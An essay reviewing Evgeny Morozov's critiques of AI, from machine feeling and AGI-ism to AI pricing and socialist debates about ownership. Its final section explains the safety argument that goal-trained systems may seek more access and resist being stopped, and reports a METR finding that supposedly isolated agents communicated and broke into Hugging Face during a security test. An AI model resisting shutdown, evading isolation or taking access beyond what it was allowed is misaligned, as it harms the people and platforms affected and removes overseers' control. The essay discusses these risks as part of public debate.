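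AI does worse at ordinary paid work, though it is improving quickly. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how much of this work AI agents can do. They collected real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design, gave agents the same briefs and files as the freelancers, and asked people to judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, at a time when GPT-5 Pro was solving about 13% of Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Agents have improved since then. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Astra's AutomationBench score was less than half its score on Tier 4.

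AI's ability is also uneven in mathematics. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Mathematicians had spent years hunting for curves of high rank when Claude beat the record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. A month later, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon. The AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, which Claude was very good at applying on a huge scale. Nobody knows whether ranks can rise forever, and answering that question seems to need a new idea, which Claude did not supply.

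If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, the claim that AI is not intelligent is false. The freelance projects and the elliptic curves show that AI's intelligence is uneven, but human intelligence is uneven too, and few people could do either job.

### Why the results do not settle the question of feeling

A test of problem-solving cannot show whether a machine has feelings. Software checked the FrontierMath answers and the 3-SAT proof, and the people who judged the freelance projects looked at the finished files, so the same work would get the same marks whether or not the program had feelings. Low marks would not show an absence of feeling either, since a dog would score zero on FrontierMath but can be hurt and may well miss an absent owner.

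The results do count against the idea, suggested by Damasio's studies of his patients, that a mind needs emotion to handle hard problems. Anyone who agrees with Morozov that machines feel nothing must now accept that something without feeling can do research mathematics. The alternative is to say that the machines have something like feeling, which would preserve the link between emotion and competence but defeat the rest of Morozov's argument.

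Asking the machines would not help much, because a model that learned from human writing can describe grief fluently whether or not it feels any. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were probably not conscious. But he thought engineers might well give later systems the things these models seemed to lack, such as senses, a body, lasting memory and unified goals. Chalmers could be wrong that these would be enough. But Morozov said "never", so his claim must also hold for a machine that has a body and remembers its past, and the shortcomings of a 2023 chatbot are not evidence about such a machine.

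## Morozov's later critique of AGI and of the companies that build AI

Since March 2023, Morozov has written less about what machines lack and more about who pays for them and who profits. People who discussed the Guardian essay describe it as an argument about the words "artificial" and "intelligent", so the safest date for his case against the companies is June 2023, when he made it in the New York Times.

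### AGI-ism and the market

"The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence" came out a few weeks after more than 350 executives and researchers signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was then touring the world to win over lawmakers. DT Next's *The true threat of Artificial Intelligence* is an abridged reprint. Morozov thought that the people building AGI, for all their worries about it, shared the ideology of AGI-ism. They believed that AGI was inevitable, better than any alternative and, in a safe version, good for everyone. He did not accuse them of bad faith. Someone who believes all this would think it immoral not to build AGI.

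Morozov called AGI-ism the "bastard child" of neoliberalism, the programme of privatisation, free trade and deregulation that Margaret Thatcher defended by saying there was no alternative. He argued that AGI-ism reinforces three neoliberal biases: that private companies do better than public bodies, that adapting to the world is better than changing it, and that efficiency matters more than social concerns.

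The bias towards private companies is the easiest to document. Hospitals, police departments and the Pentagon already relied on Silicon Valley, and Morozov expected AGI to deepen their reliance because it could be applied to any government task. The charge about efficiency is weaker, because a hospital that reads scans faster can treat more patients, which is itself a social concern. Morozov needs cases in which the saving harms somebody else, such as a benefits office that replaces its staff with a chatbot that claimants cannot argue with.

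People can also believe in AGI without being neoliberals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and the Chinese state never shared Thatcher's faith in markets. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. That is an odd request for someone who favours deregulation, although a licence can protect a company that already has one. Belief in inevitability isn't unique to neoliberals either, since many Marxists thought socialism was inevitable.

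### The forecast of higher prices

Morozov also predicted that companies would first sell AI below cost and then, once users and public agencies depended on it, charge them enough to turn a profit. He based this on Uber, which offered cities cheap rides as a substitute for public transport and expected driverless cars to bring its costs down. The cars did not arrive in time, investors wanted their money, and Uber raised fares.

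So far, the price of a given level of ability has fallen instead. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens of text. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which users preferred to the original GPT-4 in blind comparisons. Uber has to pay for a driver's time, which does not get cheaper, while the cost of computation keeps falling. Most customers can also switch to a rival's model without much trouble. The driverless cars did arrive, though late. Since 2025 Uber has been matching some passengers in Austin and Atlanta with cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company.

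Prices may still rise. In December 2024, OpenAI added a $200 monthly subscription, ten times the price of its standard one. In *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?*, Morozov (2026) compares the $600 billion that nine firms spent on AI in a year with Goldman Sachs's estimate that breaking even would take roughly $300 billion in annual AI revenue. That revenue could come from new customers rather than higher prices, or it might never come. The prediction of higher prices is most plausible for customers who cannot easily leave, such as a government department that has rebuilt its procedures around one supplier.

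### The language app and the stone

Morozov's next major essay on the subject, "The AI We Deserve", which Boston Review (2024) published that December, opens with an account of a language-learning app he had built. He cannot program, but he finished it in less than an afternoon because ChatGPT wrote the code. The app connected three AI services and produced 60 short stories in six languages, with hours of audio, in 15 minutes. The stories kept repeating words he had trouble with, such as *Vergesslichkeit*, German for "forgetfulness". He wrote that he had never used such a powerful tool in more than two decades of studying languages.

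He then divided the critics of AI into two camps. "Realists" accept the technology and want more transparency, open models or public alternatives. "Refuseniks" think its Cold War origins have tainted it beyond repair. The refuseniks had once included many of the futilitarians, who had predicted AI's failure, and Morozov now wrote that the futilitarians' position "seems in crisis". The label "futilitarian" fits his own Guardian piece only loosely, because he wrote that AI would "never" be truly intelligent, not that it would never be useful. The futilitarians have lasted longer than he expected. More than a year later, Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, still found that the left mostly hated, mocked or ignored the technology.

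Morozov himself objected that both camps take the existing kind of AI for the only possible kind. He asked what computer scientists might have built without the Cold War. In 1957 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver with support from the RAND Corporation, a military research institute. The program compared its current state with a goal and looked for steps to reduce the difference, so it needed a clear goal and fixed rules. One planned use of the Perceptron, an early neural network, was to find enemy targets in satellite pictures. Morozov argues that armies, companies and government offices wanted reliable clerks, and that researchers came to define intelligence as reaching goals somebody else has set, as a reliable clerk does.

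Morozov took his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm imagined a well-fed Stone Age man strolling through a field of stones, thinking about nothing much. The man notices a stone that would do for a spearhead, and only then does he have a project. If the spearhead goes wrong, he may find another use for the stone. Storm called this way of working "eolithism", after the chipped stones that archaeologists once mistook for early tools, and contrasted it with design, which starts from a goal and then selects materials. Morozov concludes that intelligence includes noticing what a thing might be for and changing one's aims along the way. He calls this "ecological reason".

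Morozov shows who paid for early AI, but he is less convincing about how the field would have developed under different funders. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had civilian funding from the trade ministry, and it also aimed to build machines that solve problems by logical inference. Later researchers also explored some of what Morozov says the pioneers ignored. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for programs with curiosity and boredom, which seek out whatever improves their predictions and lose interest in what they have already learned. Twenty years later Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that a program looking only for new behaviour solved a deceptive maze far more often than one trying to get closer to the exit. Morozov could reply that boredom in Schmidhuber's programs is another quantity to optimise, but Lehman and Stanley's program comes quite close to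 Storm's stroller.

Morozov thinks today's AI can help people exercise ecological reason but cannot exercise it itself. He compares asking it to do so to giving a machine a Rorschach test. The machine can say what the ink blot looks like, but its answer is hollow because it has had no upbringing that would give the picture meaning. He regards this as a point of logic that better engineering could not change. The argument is close to his Guardian argument, with upbringing in place of feeling, and it has the same limitation, because a hollow answer may still be correct and useful.

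### Who owns the stonefield

Morozov had used ChatGPT to try out his find, but all three services behind the app charged fees. The one that turned text into speech cost $99 a month, and he suspected that venture capital was subsidising even that price. The fees were like a charge to enter Storm's field. Each user also worked alone. Thousands of people had probably built similar apps, but the companies had no reason to help them share the results, because they earn more when each user asks the same questions separately.

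That is true of customers who pay by the query, as Morozov's app did. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so every extra question costs the company money. In January 2025 Altman said OpenAI was losing money on its $200 subscription because people used it so much.

Morozov looks for an alternative in the Latin America of the early 1970s. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government began Project Cybersyn, a computer system meant to help workers manage nationalised industries. In Argentina, Oscar Varsavsky wanted citizens to use computer models to compare different styles of development and choose among them. Morozov concludes that the political project has to come first, because without one even playful uses of computers tend to produce only gadgets. He concedes that the Latin American experiments failed.

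The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share Morozov's worry about corporate control but propose a more modest remedy, in which governments build public models alongside the commercial ones. This makes them realists in his terms. An advantage of their idea is that it has already been tried, without a revolution. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model whose parameters, code and training data are open to everyone. It was well behind the best commercial models.

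### A quarrel among socialists

In *Socialism After AI* (The Ideas Letter, December 2025), Morozov wrote that a language model "is not simply statistics at scale". Crawford had used nearly the same words to describe AlphaGo. He meant that venture capital, advertising markets and the scraping of cheap text had shaped the models, and that the chat window, which makes a model feel like a companion, was a product decision. He was not conceding that the models think, and on the same page he wrote that users feel "however inaccurately" that something is thinking with them. Since 2023 he had come to see AI as much more useful and politically important, but he had not changed his view on whether it thinks.

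In this essay, Morozov criticized other socialists, who he thought treated technology as neutral equipment that a better government could simply redirect. His main example was the economist Aaron Benanav, who has proposed an economy that pursues several goals, such as sustainability, care and free time, instead of profit alone. Elected investment boards would decide which large projects to fund. Morozov objected that people cannot first settle their values and then apply them to AI, because using AI changes what they value. Nobody voted on what machine-written prose should mean for teaching or authorship, and users and product teams are working it out as they go. He wanted many collective experiments, such as a city AI model trained on local documents under rules that residents set, or models for endangered languages.

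In his reply, *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav asks who would pay for them. Suppose a school district wants its own AI application, which would cost 20 to 30 million points (the investment currency in his scheme) out of an annual education budget of 100 million. Other schools would have to go without something, and Morozov does not say who would decide. Benanav adds that his boards would choose between rival projects without fixing values in advance, and that people would revise their priorities after seeing the results.

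In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, a reply from early 2026, Morozov more or less concedes the point about institutions. "The man wants blueprints; I've handed him a mood board," he writes, and "fair enough, as far as it goes." He had once hoped that better planning tools could win the argument for socialism, but gave up on that by 2020. He now thinks that capitalism persuades people by offering them the chance to make things and remake themselves, which he calls "worldmaking". He says that a person who builds a prototype with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is doing serious work under real constraints and experiences it as freedom, and that a socialism that answers with committee meetings has little appeal.

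Benanav has the better argument about money. A city's AI model needs engineers, computing power and electricity that other public projects also want, and a council needs more than enthusiasm to decide which request to refuse. Morozov better understands why people like the technology. Benanav wrote that companies kept announcing AI agents and failing to deliver them. That was already wrong about programming, and it soon became wrong about much else.

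The literary scholar Leif Weatherby disagreed with both of them in The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite*. He argues that AI grew out of the same mathematics of optimisation as post-war economics and so already embodies the capitalist way of making decisions, which makes executives the logical people for it to replace. He also points out that AI companies are already running the open-ended experiments that Morozov recommends. His example is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a version of Claude managed a vending machine, ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation and failed to make a profit. Morozov answered that he would believe in automated chief executives when an AI talked the rulers of Saudi Arabia into writing a billion-dollar cheque. Raising money is a large part of the job at an AI company, but most chief executives run firms that are not trying to raise billions.

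### From training data to chips

In September 2026, Morozov returned to half of his Guardian argument, that AI's abilities come from humans, and made it an argument about ownership. In Flamman's *Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse* ("How AI can become a force for emancipation"), he tells the story of Loren Cole, a cook in Lancashire who received a £60 parking charge in 2024. Cole contested it with ChatGPT's help, won in court, billed the parking company for his time and collected £462. Morozov calls AI the left's greatest opportunity in a century because it lets people like Cole act in ways they could not before.

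He also thinks that Cole paid for it twice. Under Frederick Taylor's factory methods, managers with stopwatches studied what skilled workers knew and handed it back to them as instruction cards. AI companies collect human skill in a similar way and rent it back by the month. Morozov believes that Cole's case almost certainly became training data, so his ingenuity went into the model and did nothing for his neighbours. He offers no evidence that OpenAI used the conversation, and the neighbours are not as badly off as he suggests, since they can ask the same chatbot, which has a free version. But they have no say in what it costs or whether it will keep helping people fight parking companies.

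Morozov discussed control of AI in a lecture at the London School of Economics on 5 October 2026. According to the abstract in STICERD's *Socialism after AI* (2026), owning the machines is no longer enough, because power also belongs to whoever controls the systems through which societies learn, create, remember and govern. Morozov connected this to Europe's search for "AI sovereignty" and to the Global South's long dependence on foreign technology. Apertus illustrates the difficulty because it belongs to the Swiss public, but its makers trained it on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose exports Washington can restrict.

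In *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?*, published on 3 December, Morozov puts AI at the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China. The US government lends to industry, buys stakes in companies, names "national champions" and is assembling an alliance to secure the supply of minerals, chips and electricity for AI. Ganz (2026), in *Morozov on Politics and Capitalism; Iris Murdoch on Existentialism*, summarises the 400-page essay as arguing that capitalism has always been political and that the state has been an active partner in production and technology from the start. This account of the AI industry is more persuasive than the one from 2023, which presented AGI as above all an ally of the free market. It also suggests that "neoliberal" is the wrong word for an industry that depends so heavily on governments.

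### Whether the real risks are political

Morozov wrote in 2023 that "the real risks of AGI are political" and that taming rebellious robots would not remove them. A year later he mentioned killer robots mainly to say that the last futilitarians had retreated to that subject.

Alan Lewis, who signed the pause letter, replied to Morozov that the danger is trusting AI blindly, whether or not it is intelligent. This is a good answer to anyone reassured by the phrase "neither artificial nor intelligent", because a doctor who accepts a wrong dose from a program harms the patient just as much if the program understands nothing.

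Many safety researchers also worry about a risk that would remain even if users were careful. Developers train AI systems to reach goals, but they can check only how a system behaves in the situations they test. A system may do well in training by pursuing something slightly different from what the developers wanted, such as a high score. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more access, more computing power and no interruptions, so a sufficiently capable system might seek more access and computing power and resist attempts to stop it. This argument starts from a point Morozov himself stressed in 2024, that engineers build AI to pursue goals, and it does not require the system to have feelings or an upbringing.

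The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was far from extinction, but safety researchers had warned about this kind of behaviour, and it is hard to describe as a purely political risk.

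The two concerns are compatible. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely argues from the left that AI poses existential risks and that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Morozov's account of the companies supports this, since a firm that owes its investors enormous returns has a reason to rush its safety tests. But changing who owns the companies would not solve the technical problem. A public laboratory that trained a powerful system would still have to find out what goals the system had learned, and it would currently have no better way to do so than OpenAI has.
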